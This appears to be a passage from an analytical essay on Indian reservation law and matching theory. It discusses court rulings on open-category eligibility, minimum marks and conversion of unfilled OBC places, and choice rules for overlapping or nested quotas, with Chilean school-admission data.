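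Aradhe's treatment of earlier cases has problems too. He wrote that the judges in *G. Kiran* had overlooked *Vikas Sankhala*, but Maheshwari discussed and distinguished that case. Aradhe also had to explain *Pradeep Kumar* (2019), in which three judges refused open places to applicants who had passed a teaching test with a relaxed mark. According to Aradhe, a mark of 60% was an essential condition in that case but not in Maharashtra, where the guidelines allowed a lower mark. The express bar in the Delhi rules, on which the judges in *Pradeep Kumar* also relied, explains the decision better.

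The Delhi ruling is open to a different objection. Narula relied mainly on a letter from September 2025, seven months after the advertisement. The employer also cited the 1998 memorandum, but that covers Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, not former soldiers. If a bar has to be in the rules when people apply, the former soldiers had a good case.

Whether an express bar is constitutional is still unsettled. The applicants in *Sajib Roy* had not challenged the memorandum, and *Dipendu Biswas* covers only higher scorers who used no relaxed requirement. The best argument for a bar comes from *Niravkumar Makwana* (2019), where the judges said that a state may grant concessions "either conditionally or unconditionally". On this argument, a government that need not raise the age limit at all may raise it for set-aside places only.

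### Shortlisting for open places

An applicant who has used no concession may still lose her chance of an open place if the recruiter draws up a separate shortlist for each category. The Rajasthan High Court did this when it hired for 2,756 clerical places. Applicants took a written test worth 300 marks, and the top scorers in each category, up to five times the number of places, went on to a typing test worth 100. The cut-offs were 196.35 marks for the general list, 202.44 for the Scheduled Caste list and 230.44 for the Other Backward Classes list (Datta 2025, *Rajasthan High Court v. Rajat Yadav*). The recruiters considered protected applicants only for their own group's list, so someone from the Other Backward Classes with 220 marks went no further, although she had outscored many people on the general list.

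An applicant who missed her group's shortlist could have made the general one by not declaring her class. The shortlists therefore had the same fault as Brazil's five pools. The high court's own judges ruled against its recruiters, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in December 2025. Under the ruling, the recruiter must first draw up the open shortlist from all applicants by score, and then the group lists from those who remain. After the typing test, it ranks everyone again by total marks and fills the open places first. An applicant who made the open shortlist but types badly can still compete for a set-aside place.

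The recruiters objected that protected applicants would benefit twice from moving to the open list, once at each stage. Datta answered that an applicant who qualifies on marks alone does not use a reservation at either stage. All the successful applicants scored more than 65% in the written test, where the general pass mark was 50%, so the lower pass marks for protected groups had made no difference to them.

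The ruling applies less clearly to preliminary tests whose marks don't count towards the final score. For such tests, an earlier judgment, *Chattar Singh* (1996), had let recruiters settle claims to open places at the final stage. Datta accepted that judgment and pointed out that the written test in Rajasthan made up 75% of the total. But he also reasoned that applicants who qualify for an open list on marks are not using a reservation, which is equally true when the marks don't count later. He added that contrary recruitment rules would prevail if they were constitutional. He also made an exception for a protected applicant who would lose a preferred post by taking an open place, allowing her to use the set-aside instead so that the better post does not go to a lower scorer from her own group.

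A general-category applicant has no corresponding right to keep protected applicants out of the open places. *Airport Authority of India v. Sham Krishna B* (Justice Sharma, 2026) concerned recruitment for 245 places in the airport fire service, 122 of them open. The authority had filled all the open places by score, counting members of protected groups who had used no concession. It had filled only 10 of the 78 places for Other Backward Classes. Sham Krishna, who was tenth on the waiting list for open places, argued that the protected applicants should move to their groups' vacant places and leave the open ones to the general category.

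His proposal would have filled more places, but everyone with an open place had outscored him, so he had no justified envy. Moving the others would also have violated compliance with set-asides. The Supreme Court allowed the authority's appeal, according to Verdictum's *Reserved Category Candidate Scoring Above General Cut-Off Must Be Treated As Qualified*.

### The cost of accepting a fee waiver

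The judges in these cases did not discuss incentives, so the following argument is an inference from the definitions of justified envy and incentive compatibility. Suppose a recruiter has only one place, and it is open. Applicant c, from a protected group, scores 80, and applicant g, from the general category, scores 70. The recruiter waives a 500-rupee fee for c's group.

| | c accepts the waiver | c pays the fee |
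|---|---|---|
| No bar on concessions | c gets the place | c gets the place |
| Anyone who used a concession is barred from open places | g gets the place | c gets the place |

If using a concession bars applicants from open places, c loses a job because she claimed a waiver that saved her 500 rupees. She outscores g, and no set-aside or minimum guarantee explains why g was chosen, so she has justified envy if she counts as eligible for the open place. The rule is also not incentive compatible, because c had a reason to hide her group, or at least not to claim the waiver.

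The recruiter can reply that only people who have used no concession are eligible for open places. Under that rule, c's envy is no longer justified, but she still has a reason to turn down the waiver, because what she puts on the form determines her eligibility. If the form lets her declare her group and still pay the fee, she can keep her claims to both open and set-aside places. If it doesn't, she has to give up her claim to any set-aside place to stay eligible for the open ones. Poor applicants, for whom the waiver largely exists, are the least able to pay the fee.

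A higher age limit works differently. If c is 25 and the ordinary limit is 23, she can't enter at all without the concession, so she gains nothing by hiding her group. Defining eligibility for open places to exclude her then removes both problems. The same is true of an applicant who could not have passed the preliminary test at the ordinary mark. The fairness conditions don't settle the dispute over these concessions, because whether c has justified envy depends on whether she was eligible for an open place, which is what the two sides disagree about.

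The consequences within a group can still be hard to defend. Suppose the cut-off is 70 for open places and 78 for the group's set-aside places. A member aged 22 with 72 marks takes an open place, while a member aged 25 with 75 marks gets no place. This doesn't violate merit within the group only because the older applicant is not eligible for an open place.

The bar can also harm someone who never used a concession. This can happen if the example also has a set-aside place and a second member of c's group, who paid the fee and scored 60. Without the bar, c takes the open place and the second member takes the set-aside one. With the bar, g takes the open place, c takes the set-aside one, and the second member gets no place.

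A recruiter can avoid the problem with fees by exempting fee concessions from the bar. Rajasthan did this in a 2008 circular, quoted by Datta, that barred applicants from open places if they had used any concession "other than that relating to payment of examination fee". The central government's memorandum does not list fee concessions among its examples, but the list ends with "etc.", and Bagchi's rule would allow a recruiter to add them.

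## Minimum marks and reserved places that stay empty

A lower pass mark, one of the concessions that Indian courts argue about, also affects how many reserved places are filled. An authority may want to give reserved places only to members of the group, refuse anyone below a minimum mark, and leave no place empty. It can do all three only if enough members of the group reach the minimum. If too few do, it has to lower the mark, leave places empty, or give them to people outside the group. Indian lawyers call the last option *de-reservation*, because it turns a reserved place into an open one.

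Non-wastefulness allows an authority either to leave a reserved place empty or to convert it, because nobody outside the group is eligible for the place until the authority converts it. The law therefore has to specify the minimum mark and when to convert an empty place. Indian judges did this mainly in cases about places for the Other Backward Classes (OBC) at central universities.

### Two meanings of "cut-off"

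A 2006 statute reserved 27% of the places in central educational institutions for the OBC. Five Supreme Court judges upheld it in April 2008, in *Ashoka Kumar Thakur v. Union of India*. Their joint order set no minimum marks, but some of the separate opinions discussed them. Justice Pasayat, writing for himself and Justice Thakker, suggested that the minimum for OBC applicants might be five marks below the minimum for the general category. Justice Bhandari wanted a gap of no more than ten marks out of 100, though he called this "only a recommendation". All three thought that any reserved places still empty should go to the general category.

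P.V. Indiresan then asked the Supreme Court of India to make the ten-mark limit binding and to order that empty OBC places revert automatically. In October 2008, the judges ruled in *P.V. Indiresan & Ors. versus Union of India* (2008) that the OBC cut-off could be at most "10% below the cut-off marks of general category candidates". They did not order automatic reversion, writing only that institutions "may endeavour" to fill empty places with "other eligible students". It is unclear whether that phrase refers to students from outside the OBC.

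The order did not define "cut-off marks". The phrase can mean the mark an applicant needs to compete, which an institution announces beforehand. It can also mean the mark of the last person who won a place, which nobody knows until the competition is over.

Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi chose the second meaning. For two years it filled the open places first, noted the mark of the last person admitted, and accepted OBC applicants only if they were within 10% of that mark. As a result, many OBC places went to other applicants. In June 2010 the university's deans decided to fix the OBC minimum in advance instead, at 36 marks for research degrees, compared with the general minimum of 40. A students' association threatened contempt proceedings, the university took legal advice, and within a month the deans returned to the old procedure. Two OBC students sued and won in the Delhi High Court.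 Indiresan, who had not been a party to the case, appealed.

### The 2011 judgment

In the Supreme Court of India's *P.V. Indiresan vs Union of India & Ors* (2011), Justice Raveendran illustrated the dispute with a course that has 100 places, of which 50 are open and 27 are reserved for the OBC. The last person to win an open place has 80 marks, and the announced OBC minimum is 45. After some OBC applicants have won open places, 75 remain. Twenty of them have between 72 and 79 marks, and the other 55 have between 46 and 71. Under the university's procedure the threshold is 72, so only the 20 get in and the other seven OBC places go to applicants outside the OBC. If only the announced minimum counts, the next seven applicants on the OBC list take those places.

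Raveendran, who had been one of the five judges in 2008, ruled that "cut-off" meant the announced minimum. The permitted gap is a tenth of the general minimum, so if the general minimum is 50, the OBC minimum may not be lower than 45. Much of his opinion lists earlier judgments that used "cut-off" in this sense, which shows only that the reading was possible. Pasayat's wording is better evidence, because he had measured his five marks from the "minimum eligibility marks" for the general category.

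Raveendran also called the university's procedure "arbitrary and discriminatory", because it changed the conditions of entry after people had applied. An OBC applicant could have 70% when the announced minimum was 40% and still be refused. Applicants never know in advance what score will win a place, but they usually lose because better applicants have filled the places. The OBC applicants were refused while places for their group were still free. Under Raveendran's principle, an institution may not turn down anyone who meets the announced minimum and ranks high enough on the list for the number of places.

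The judges in 2008 had wanted to limit the gap in marks between the people admitted, but a fixed minimum limits only the gap between the entry conditions. If OBC applicants were scarcer in Raveendran's example, one with 46 marks could get in even though everyone admitted to an open place had at least 80.

The judgment also made conversion compulsory, but only when no OBC applicants with the minimum marks are left on the list. The judges left in place the conversions already completed that year and gave institutions until 31 August, 13 days after the judgment, to fill the remaining places. They did not decide Indiresan's further argument that OBC applicants who win open places should count towards the 27%. Accepting it would have turned the OBC set-aside in universities into a minimum guarantee.

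According to the magazine Frontline, some institutions had exploited the confusion over "cut-off" to keep OBC places vacant. Bhandari had wanted the government to appoint a committee to consider the permitted gap. The Ministry of Human Resource Development's *Cut Off Marks for OBC Students* (2012), a written answer to parliament, cited the 2011 judgment as the government's reason for not having such a committee.

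### Who may convert a place, and when

In *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India*, Aygün and Turhan mistakenly cite a Delhi judgment of 18 May 2026 as confirming the conversion rule. The two judges disagreed, and a third ruled against conversion in July.

The Delhi High Court case *National Board of Examinations in Medical Sciences versus Dr. Aditi Panwar* (2026) concerned a training place in radiology at a government hospital in Panchkula, Haryana. It was the hospital's only radiology place for doctors with a diploma, and it was reserved for the Other Backward Classes (OBC). No OBC applicant passed the examination in that subject. Panwar, a general-category applicant ranked 142nd, had listed the hospital as her first choice although she was not eligible. She turned down a place at a private hospital and sued. In June 2025 a single judge ordered the examination board to convert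 the place and offer it, by merit, to everyone who had listed it.

On appeal, Justice Shukla agreed with the conversion but thought the order should have gone to the central government. He relied on *Ashoka Kumar Thakur* and *Indiresan* and reasoned that an empty place helps neither the OBCs nor the public. Justice Hari Shankar replied that only the executive may convert a reserved place, unless a statute or binding instruction requires the conversion. He did not discuss the conversion rule in *Indiresan*, which Shukla had quoted. That rule is addressed to central educational institutions, and it isn't obvious that it covers a training place in a Haryana hospital.

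Hari Shankar quoted a warning from a 1997 Supreme Court judgment, *K.L. Narasimhan*, that selectors sometimes pass over qualified members of the Scheduled Castes and Tribes so that reserved posts appear impossible to fill. This is a serious argument against easy conversion, which rewards an authority for finding nobody suitable. The argument is weaker in Panwar's case, because a national examination had determined who qualified.

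His point about the other applicants is more relevant. As many as 141 general-category applicants ranked above Panwar, and some of them may have wanted the Panchkula place but not listed it because they weren't eligible. Offering it only to people who had listed it would have favoured the one who ignored the announcement. Hari Shankar added that the place need not stay empty, because the board had decided in 2024 to move unfilled places to another course for doctors without a diploma. Shukla considered this a last resort, since the place existed to train diploma holders.

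Justice Mehta broke the tie on 29 July 2026, in a Delhi High Court judgment in the same case. He held that a court may not order a conversion once the authority has published the list of places and applicants have filed their choices, but he rejected an absolute ban on such orders. He also told the board that in future, if fewer members of a group pass than there are places for them, it must obtain the state's approval and convert the surplus in advance.

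His solution, like the one in *Indiresan*, has the merit of letting applicants know the terms before they choose. It works when the examination causes the shortage, but not when people win a place and never turn up, a case Mehta mentioned. Meanwhile, an interim order in the lawsuit, which was about avoiding waste, had kept the Panchkula place empty for a year, since July 2025.

### A threshold that undermines itself

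Aygün and Turhan examine what would have followed if the courts had accepted an OBC threshold set λ marks below the lowest score among holders of open places. OBC applicants below the threshold may not have an OBC place, and those who reach it may be left without a place only if the OBC places are full.

Without conversion, this can be very wasteful. Suppose there is one open place and two OBC places, and λ is ten. A general-category applicant scores 90, and two OBC applicants score 85 and 84. The threshold is 80, so all three get in. If another general-category applicant, who scored 100, joins them, she takes the open place and the threshold rises to 90. Both OBC applicants are now ineligible, so one person gets in instead of three. Aygün and Turhan note that high schools in Wuhan, China, had a similar limit of 30 points for reserved places until 2024.

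Conversion would fill the empty places, but if converted places count when the authority works out the last open admission, conversion can lower the minimum mark enough that a rejected applicant would have qualified. Suppose there is one open place and one OBC place, and the OBC minimum is ten marks below the last open admission. Two general-category applicants score 90 and 80, and an OBC applicant scores 75. The minimum is first 80, so the OBC applicant is rejected and the converted place goes to the general-category applicant with 80. The minimum then falls to 70, which the OBC applicant meets.

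1. The applicant on 90 takes the open place. The OBC threshold is 80, so the applicant on 75 is not eligible, and the authority converts the OBC place.
2. The applicant on 80 wins the converted place. The last open admission is now 80, so the threshold falls to 70, and the OBC applicant was eligible after all.
3. If the OBC applicant takes the place instead, the last open admission is 90 again. The threshold returns to 80, and she is not eligible.

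The applicant on 90 must have the original open place, so only two other possibilities remain. If the authority leaves the second place empty, it fails to convert a place that people want. If it gives the OBC applicant the converted place as an open one, she gets it ahead of someone with a higher score. So no assignment satisfies all four conditions: open places for the highest scorers, respect for merit, the derived threshold, and conversion. Aygün and Turhan prove this theorem with scores of 100, 90 and 89.

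If the general-category applicants have 90 and 80 marks, the contradiction arises only when the OBC applicant has at least 70 marks but fewer than 80. Below 70 she is ineligible whichever admission counts as the last, and above 80 she is eligible from the start.

An authority can avoid this circularity by fixing the threshold in advance or by deriving it only from the original open places, as Jawaharlal Nehru University did.

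| How the OBC threshold is set | Empty OBC places | Who gets in, out of 90, 80 and 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten below the last open admission | stay empty | 90 |
| Ten below the last open admission, counting converted places | become open | no consistent answer |
| Ten below the last original open admission | become open | 90 and 80 |
| Fixed in advance at 45 | become open if nobody eligible is left | 90 and 75 |

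Aygün and Turhan treat their findings as an economic justification for *Indiresan*. The impossibility theorem supports the ruling only partially, because the procedure that the judges struck down avoids the contradiction. Aygün and Turhan also object that this procedure fails the substitutes condition, which matters when applicants rank several institutions. For a single institution, both procedures fill the same number of places if the authority fills the converted ones last. In that case, only the legal objections to the university's procedure remain, that applicants could not know the threshold and that eligible OBC applicants lost places meant for them.

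The university's procedure even does better by merit domination, which compares scores rank by rank. The pair on 90 and 80 dominates the pair on 90 and 75. Aygün and Turhan prove that whenever the derived threshold is at least as high as the fixed one, the university's selection dominates the other unless the two are identical. The derived threshold is likely to be that high at selective institutions. In the 2025 entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, the minimum was 74 marks out of 360 for the common list and 66 for the OBC list, but many courses required far more.

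### Filling converted places last, or starting again

The judges in *Indiresan* did not specify when an authority should fill the converted places. It can fill them last, after all the reserved places, which Aygün and Turhan call forward transfer. Or it can use what they call backward transfer, adding the converted places to the open places and rerunning the whole procedure, and repeating this until no OBC place is empty. India's engineering colleges use backward transfer.

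One example has seven places: three open, two for the Other Backward Classes (OBC), and one each for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. The minimum mark for OBC candidates is fixed at 80. Only one OBC candidate applies, so one OBC place becomes open.

| Applicant and score | Converted place filled last | Procedure run again |
|---|---|---|
| General category, 100, 99 and 98 | open places | open places |
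| Scheduled Caste, 97 | Scheduled Caste place | open place |
| General category, 96 | converted place | rejected |
| OBC, 85 | OBC place | OBC place |
| Scheduled Tribe, 84 | Scheduled Tribe place | Scheduled Tribe place |
| Scheduled Caste, 83 | rejected | Scheduled Caste place |

The two selections differ by one person. Filling the converted place last admits the general-category applicant who scored 96, while rerunning the procedure admits the Scheduled Caste applicant who scored 83. The first selection therefore merit-dominates the second.

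This is true in general if the OBC minimum is fixed in advance. Let S be the people selected before any conversion, and k the number of empty OBC places. Everyone in S still gets in wherever the authority puts the converted places in the sequence, because extra open places can only draw rivals away from the reserved ones. Filling the converted places last adds the k highest scorers outside S. Every other sequence adds at most k people from the same pool, so it can't produce a higher score at any rank. The hard part of the proof is showing that nobody in S loses a place even though the number of converted places can change with each run.

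Running the procedure again can also leave a place empty. Suppose the Scheduled Caste applicant who scored 83 does not apply. The one who scored 97 still moves to an open place, and nobody else can take the Scheduled Caste place, because only OBC places convert in this model. The applicant who scored 96 is rejected while that place stays empty. If the authority fills the converted place last, all seven places are filled.

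Merit domination doesn't depend on which groups the selected people belong to. Choosing by score alone dominates every other way of filling the same number of places, so the measure can't be used to show that a reservation is working. In the example, selecting the higher scorer leaves the Scheduled Castes with one place instead of two. Neither selection involves justified envy, because the applicant who scored 96 has no claim to a reserved place and the one who scored 83 has the lowest score.

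If a converted place counts as an open place, filling it last conflicts with compliance with set-asides. The Scheduled Caste applicant on 97 takes her group's place, while someone with a lower score holds an open one. If she hid her caste, she would win the converted place, and her group's place would go to the applicant on 83. She would gain nothing herself, so the rule is still incentive compatible, but her group gets one place fewer when she declares her caste.

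The designers of the engineering system had a related reason for starting again, which was to keep the cut-off for open places above those for reserved ones. When the authority fills the converted place last, the lowest score in an open place is 96, while the Scheduled Caste place goes to someone with 97.

In *Indiresan* the judges wrote only that empty OBC places become "general category seats". A literal reading would bar Scheduled Caste applicants from these places. Aygün and Turhan reasonably take the phrase to mean open places, as the engineering colleges do. On that reading, filling the converted place last violates compliance with set-asides.

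## Applicants who belong to more than one protected group

A disabled woman qualifies for both the minimum guarantee for women and the one for disabled people. If she gets a place, the authority has to decide which guarantees she counts towards. She counts towards only one under *one-to-one counting* and towards every guarantee she qualifies for under *one-to-all counting*. If one place is guaranteed to women and one to disabled people, admitting her meets both guarantees under one-to-all counting, but one-to-one counting also requires admitting another woman or another disabled person.

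Indian law does not specify which method to use. According to Aygün and Turhan, authorities have used both, and the state of Odisha requires one-to-all counting. Sönmez and Yenmez assume one-to-one counting in the general version of their theory, partly because many Indian authorities announce a number of places for each pairing of a category with a trait, such as Scheduled Caste women. This is weak evidence, because an announcement of three places for women and one for disabled people could equally be setting minimums, with a disabled woman counting toward both. Sönmez and Yenmez did find one recruitment whose rules explicitly specified one-to-one counting.

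### How one admission can depend on another

Their other reason is technical. Suppose there are two places, one guaranteed to a woman and one to a disabled person. In the table, "man" and "woman" mean applicants without a disability.

| Who applies, best score first | Selected under one-to-all counting | Selected under one-to-one counting |
|---|---|---|
| man, disabled woman, woman, disabled man | man and disabled woman | disabled woman and woman |
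| man, woman, disabled man | woman and disabled man | woman and disabled man |

Under one-to-all counting, the man gets in only if the disabled woman applies. She meets both guarantees, which frees the other place for him as the highest scorer. Without her, it takes two people to meet the guarantees, so he is rejected despite having the best score. This breaks the *substitutes condition*, which requires that anyone selected from a pool would still be selected if somebody else left it. Under one-to-one counting, he is rejected whether or not she applies.

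One-to-all counting can also leave several selections with no fairness condition to choose between them. Suppose the disabled woman is moved to the bottom of the ranking, making the order man, woman, disabled man, disabled woman. The authority can take the man and the disabled woman, or the woman and the disabled man. Both pairs meet both guarantees, and replacing anyone in either pair with a higher-scoring rejected applicant would leave a guarantee unmet. Neither pair merit-dominates the other, because the first has the higher top scorer and the second has the higher second scorer. With many traits, it also becomes computationally hard to determine which sets of applicants meet all the guarantees.

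These are good reasons for a theorist to prefer one-to-one counting, but they don't show that a legislature intended it. A legislature that wanted to meet its minimums while leaving as many places as possible to open competition would choose one-to-all counting and accept the complications.

### Why a fixed order of groups fails

Even under one-to-one counting, the authority has to decide which guarantee the disabled woman should count towards. The obvious method is to fill the groups' guaranteed places in a fixed order. Sönmez and Yenmez show how this can go wrong, using an example with three applicants and two places, one guaranteed to each group.

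| Applicant, best score first | Disabled people's place filled first | Women's place filled first |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled woman | disabled people's place | women's place |
| Disabled man | rejected | disabled people's place |
| Woman without a disability | women's place | rejected |

If the authority fills the disabled people's place first, the disabled woman takes it, and the only woman left takes the women's place. The disabled man gets no place, even though he has the second-best score. Both guarantees would also be met if the disabled woman took the women's place and he took the disabled people's place, so filling the places in this order benefits only the applicant with the lowest score.

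Filling the women's place first works here but not in general. If the last two applicants swap ranks, an authority using that order rejects the woman, who now has the second-best score, and admits the disabled man below her. The right order depends on who applies, so an authority can't choose it in advance.

A fixed order can also leave a guarantee unmet. Suppose the applicant in second position is a man without a disability. If the authority fills the women's place first, the disabled woman takes it. No other applicant is disabled, so the disabled people's place goes to the man on score. If she had taken that place instead, the other woman could have filled the women's place. This is a failure only under one-to-one counting, because under one-to-all counting the disabled woman meets both guarantees by herself.

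### The meritorious horizontal rule

Sönmez and Yenmez's solution is to wait until the authority knows who else has been selected before deciding which guaranteed place each person fills. In a diagram with applicants on one side and guaranteed places on the other, a line connects each applicant to every place whose trait she has. A *matching* is a set of these lines in which no person or place appears more than once. For any set X of people, n(X) is the largest number of guaranteed places that a matching can fill with them. When nobody has more than one trait, n(X) equals the simpler count used for the two-step rule.

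The *meritorious horizontal rule* fills one kind of place, such as the open places, as follows:

1. Select the highest scorer who has a trait with a guaranteed place.
2. Select the highest-scoring remaining applicant who would raise n, moving the people already selected to different guaranteed places if necessary. Repeat until nobody can raise it.
3. Give any places that remain to the highest scorers who are still without one.

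The moves in step 2 can involve several people. Suppose there are three places, one guaranteed to women, one to disabled people and one to former soldiers. The applicants, in order of score, are a disabled woman (a), a disabled man who is a former soldier (b), another male former soldier (c) and a woman who belongs to neither of the other groups (d).

| After selecting | Women's place | Disabled people's place | Former soldiers' place |
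|---|---|---|---|
| a | empty | a | empty |
| b | empty | a | b |
| c | a | b | c |

To make room for c, the authority moves b to the disabled people's place and a to the women's place. This admits the three best applicants and meets all three guarantees. Filling the places in a fixed order, with disabled people first, then former soldiers, then women, would have left a and b where they were, given the women's place to d, and rejected c. Standard algorithms find the largest matching quickly, so nobody has to search for these moves by hand.

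For a single kind of place, Theorem 2 in the article shows that this is the only rule that meets three of the four conditions behind the two-step rule: non-wastefulness, maximal accommodation of the guarantees and no justified envy, all restated with the new n. Any other selection that fills the places and as many of the guaranteed ones as this rule does includes someone whom a higher-scoring rejected applicant could replace without lowering n, so the rejected applicant has justified envy.

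The rule's selection also merit-dominates every other selection that fills as many guaranteed places. For the people chosen in steps 1 and 2, the proof uses the fact that if some k people can fill k guaranteed places, and another set of k − 1 people can fill k − 1, then one of the k can join the smaller set and the enlarged set can fill k. Suppose the kth-best holder of a guaranteed place in a rival selection outscored the rule's kth choice. Then the rival's best k would all outscore that choice, and one of them could have joined the rule's first k − 1. The rule would have selected that person instead, so no such rival exists. The argument goes back to a theorem the mathematician David Gale published in 1968, and Sönmez and Yenmez extend it to the places filled in step 3.

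If there are also set-asides, the authority applies the rule first to the open places, for which every applicant competes, and then to each group's set-aside places. Theorem 3 shows that this is the only rule that meets all four conditions when applicants may have several traits. It is also incentive compatible, so a disabled woman can't gain by concealing her disability or her caste.

The legal support is weaker here than for the two-step rule. Indian courts have hardly considered people with two traits in their judgments on minimum guarantees, and Sönmez and Yenmez describe their conditions as natural extensions of what the Supreme Court required. Their theorems show what an authority should do once it has adopted one-to-one counting, but not why it should adopt it.

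### One guarantee inside another

One-to-all counting works well when the groups are nested, meaning that any two groups either share no members or one contains the other. India's 2016 disability law reserves 4% of places for disabled people, including 1% for people who are blind or have low vision and 1% for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. Tamil Nadu similarly reserves places for poor widows within its reservation for women.

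For such cases Aygün and Turhan propose the *hierarchical choice rule*, which works from the inside out:

1. For each innermost group, select its highest scorers until its guarantee is met or its members run out.
2. For each group that contains one of these, count the members already selected and add the highest-scoring others until its own guarantee is met.
3. Continue outwards in the same way, and then fill the remaining places by score.

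The guarantees must be consistent, so those of the subgroups may not add up to more than that of the group around them.

Suppose two of three places are guaranteed to disabled people, and one of those two to a blind person. From highest to lowest score, the applicants are one without a disability, two who are disabled but sighted, and one who is blind. Under the rule, the authority selects the blind applicant, then the higher-scoring of the two sighted disabled applicants, and then the top scorer. If it started with the larger group, it would select both sighted disabled applicants and then have to give the last place to the blind applicant. This would exclude the top scorer, even though both guarantees could be met without doing so.

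Aygün and Turhan's merit-domination result for nested guarantees, mentioned earlier, is about this rule. They also prove that the rule satisfies the substitutes condition, so nobody's admission depends on a competitor also applying. But if two groups overlap without one containing the other, then for some numbers of places and sets of applicants, no rule can meet the guarantees, satisfy the substitutes condition and avoid merit-dominated selections. Women and disabled people overlap in this way, so the hierarchical rule does not settle the case of the disabled woman.

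For nested groups, one-to-one counting makes the reservation larger. Suppose there are 100 places, with 4% guaranteed to disabled people and, within that, 1% to blind people. One-to-all counting requires at least four disabled people, including at least one blind person. One-to-one counting requires at least five, because the blind person who fills the smaller guarantee no longer counts towards the larger one. Including a 1% guarantee for deaf people raises the number to six. Aygün and Turhan rightly object that this adds the smaller guarantees to the 4%, when they should be part of it.

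An authority that prefers one-to-one counting could avoid the excess by announcing two places for any disabled person, plus one for a blind person and one for a deaf person. But if no blind person applied, the number of places guaranteed to disabled people would drop from four to three, whereas one-to-all counting would still require four.

Aygün and Turhan describe the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between merit and affirmative action. Every selection that meets the guarantees under one-to-one counting also meets them under one-to-all counting, so the best selection under one-to-all counting is at least as good on merit. Any change that loosened a guarantee would have the same effect, including abolishing it. The text of the disability law is a better guide to the choice than this trade-off, because it places the 1% inside the 4%.

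### When each group has its own ranking

All these rules assume a single merit score ranks everyone for every place. In *Overlapping Reserves Without a Common Priority*, Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez (2026) drop that assumption. They study Chile's national school admissions system, in which some schools reserve places both for disadvantaged pupils and for pupils with excellent academic records. Some pupils qualify for both kinds of place, and each kind has its own ranking.

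Suppose a school has one place of each kind. Pupil x qualifies for both and comes first in both rankings. Pupil y qualifies only as disadvantaged, and pupil z only on academic record. The school has two options:

- x takes the disadvantaged place and z the excellence place.
- x takes the excellence place and y the disadvantaged place.

Both options fill both places and respect both rankings. If a single score ranked y above z, the school would have to choose y, as in the example of the disabled woman. Here no ranking compares y with z for a place that both could hold, so the school has no reason, based on fairness or the number of reserved places filled, to admit one rather than the other. The procedure's designer must decide which ranking comes first. If the disadvantaged ranking comes first, x takes the disadvantaged place and z gets in, but if the excellence ranking comes first, y gets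 in.

An authority can't avoid this by deciding each case separately. For two kinds of reserved place, Doğan and colleagues consider rules that fill as many of them as possible, respect both rankings, and give the same result when a rejected applicant or an unused qualification is removed. Any such rule that resolves every conflict like the one between y and z in favour of the same ranking always selects the same people as a rule with a fixed order. Inventing an overall ranking does not help either. In their six-pupil example, whatever overall ranking the authority adopts, at least one school has no permissible selection that merit-dominates the rest.

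Their own rule follows a fixed order of groups without the waste that Sönmez and Yenmez found in simpler versions. It gives an applicant a certain type of place only if the school can still fill as many reserved places as possible. Groups that share a ranking can be treated as one class, and within that class the rule leaves open which place each person fills. If all groups form a single class, the rule selects the same people as the meritorious horizontal rule.

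Filling one kind of reserved place first tends to help applicants who qualify only for the other kind. If a school fills its excellence places first, pupils who qualify for both kinds take some of them, which leaves more of the places for disadvantaged pupils to those who qualify only for them. Doğan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of applicants, no one who qualifies for only one kind can lose a reserved place when the school switches to filling the other kind first.

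### What the Chilean data show

To see how much this matters in practice, Doğan and colleagues reconstructed the Chilean procedure from public records for 2017 to 2025. Their reconstruction reproduces all 3,795,168 published results. The records don't show which kind of place each pupil took, so findings about reserved places depend on the reconstruction.

They found 127 cases in which a grade at a school had both kinds of reserved place in a given year. Of the applicants to these grades who qualified for at least one kind, 35.1% qualified for both. In 121 of the 127 cases, no single ranking could have reproduced both rankings of those applicants.

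Chile considers most new applicants for excellence places before places reserved for disadvantaged pupils. It does not check whether this leaves reserved places without eligible pupils in them, and pupils who aren't disadvantaged can end up in places meant for those who are. The table compares that procedure with one that reverses the order of these two kinds of places.

| | Order in use | Order reversed |
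|---|---|---|
| Cases with an avoidable shortfall, out of 127 | 25 | 104 |
| Reserved places that eligible pupils could have held but didn't | 285 | 962 |
| Of these, places in cases where a rejected pupil had a claim | 21 | 591 |

Under the order in use, most of the shortfall did not affect who was admitted. Typically, a pupil who qualified for both kinds of place held an excellence place, while one who qualified only on academic record held a disadvantaged place. The school could have swapped their places without admitting anyone new. With the order reversed, there are more failures and they are more serious, although rejected pupils could have gained at most 591 places. Chilean law does not specify the order, so the better result came from how the designers implemented the system.

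The problem has also become rare. Cases peaked at 35 in 2019, and there have been three a year since 2023, all at one school.

A version of Doğan and colleagues' rule, adapted to protect siblings and pupils already at a school, removes the shortfall under either order. With excellence places first, it changes only 89 of the 3.8 million results. Its two orders produce different results in 1,185 cases, with the pupil better off in 591 when excellence places come first and in 594 when disadvantaged places do. Among the pupils affected, 81.3% of those who qualified only as disadvantaged did better with excellence places first, while 81.9% of those who qualified only on academic record did better with disadvantaged places first. The simulation takes families' applications as given and includes knock-on effects between schools, which the theorem leaves out, so its agreement with the theorem was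 not guaranteed.

### India's quota for the economically weaker sections

India's caste-based set-asides don't overlap, because nobody belongs to more than one of the groups. It therefore makes no difference whether an authority fills the Scheduled Caste places before or after those for the Other Backward Classes. The set-aside for Economically Weaker Sections (EWS) could have created an overlap, since many members of these groups are poor. The constitutional amendment of 2019 prevented this by allowing the state to reserve up to 10% of places for economically weaker citizens "other than" the Scheduled Castes, the Scheduled Tribes and the Other Backward Classes below the creamy layer (Supreme Court of India, *Janhit Abhiyan versus Union of India*, 2022).

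A poor Scheduled Caste applicant can miss out while a general-category applicant with a lower score takes an EWS place. She has no justified envy under the formal definition, because she was not eligible for that place. Her complaint is about the eligibility rule, which the fairness conditions take as given.

The challengers argued that the exclusion was discriminatory. On the last day of the hearings, their lead counsel, Mohan Gopal, proposed a compromise that would keep the quota but open it to poor people of every caste. The judges upheld the amendment, including the exclusion, by three votes to two.

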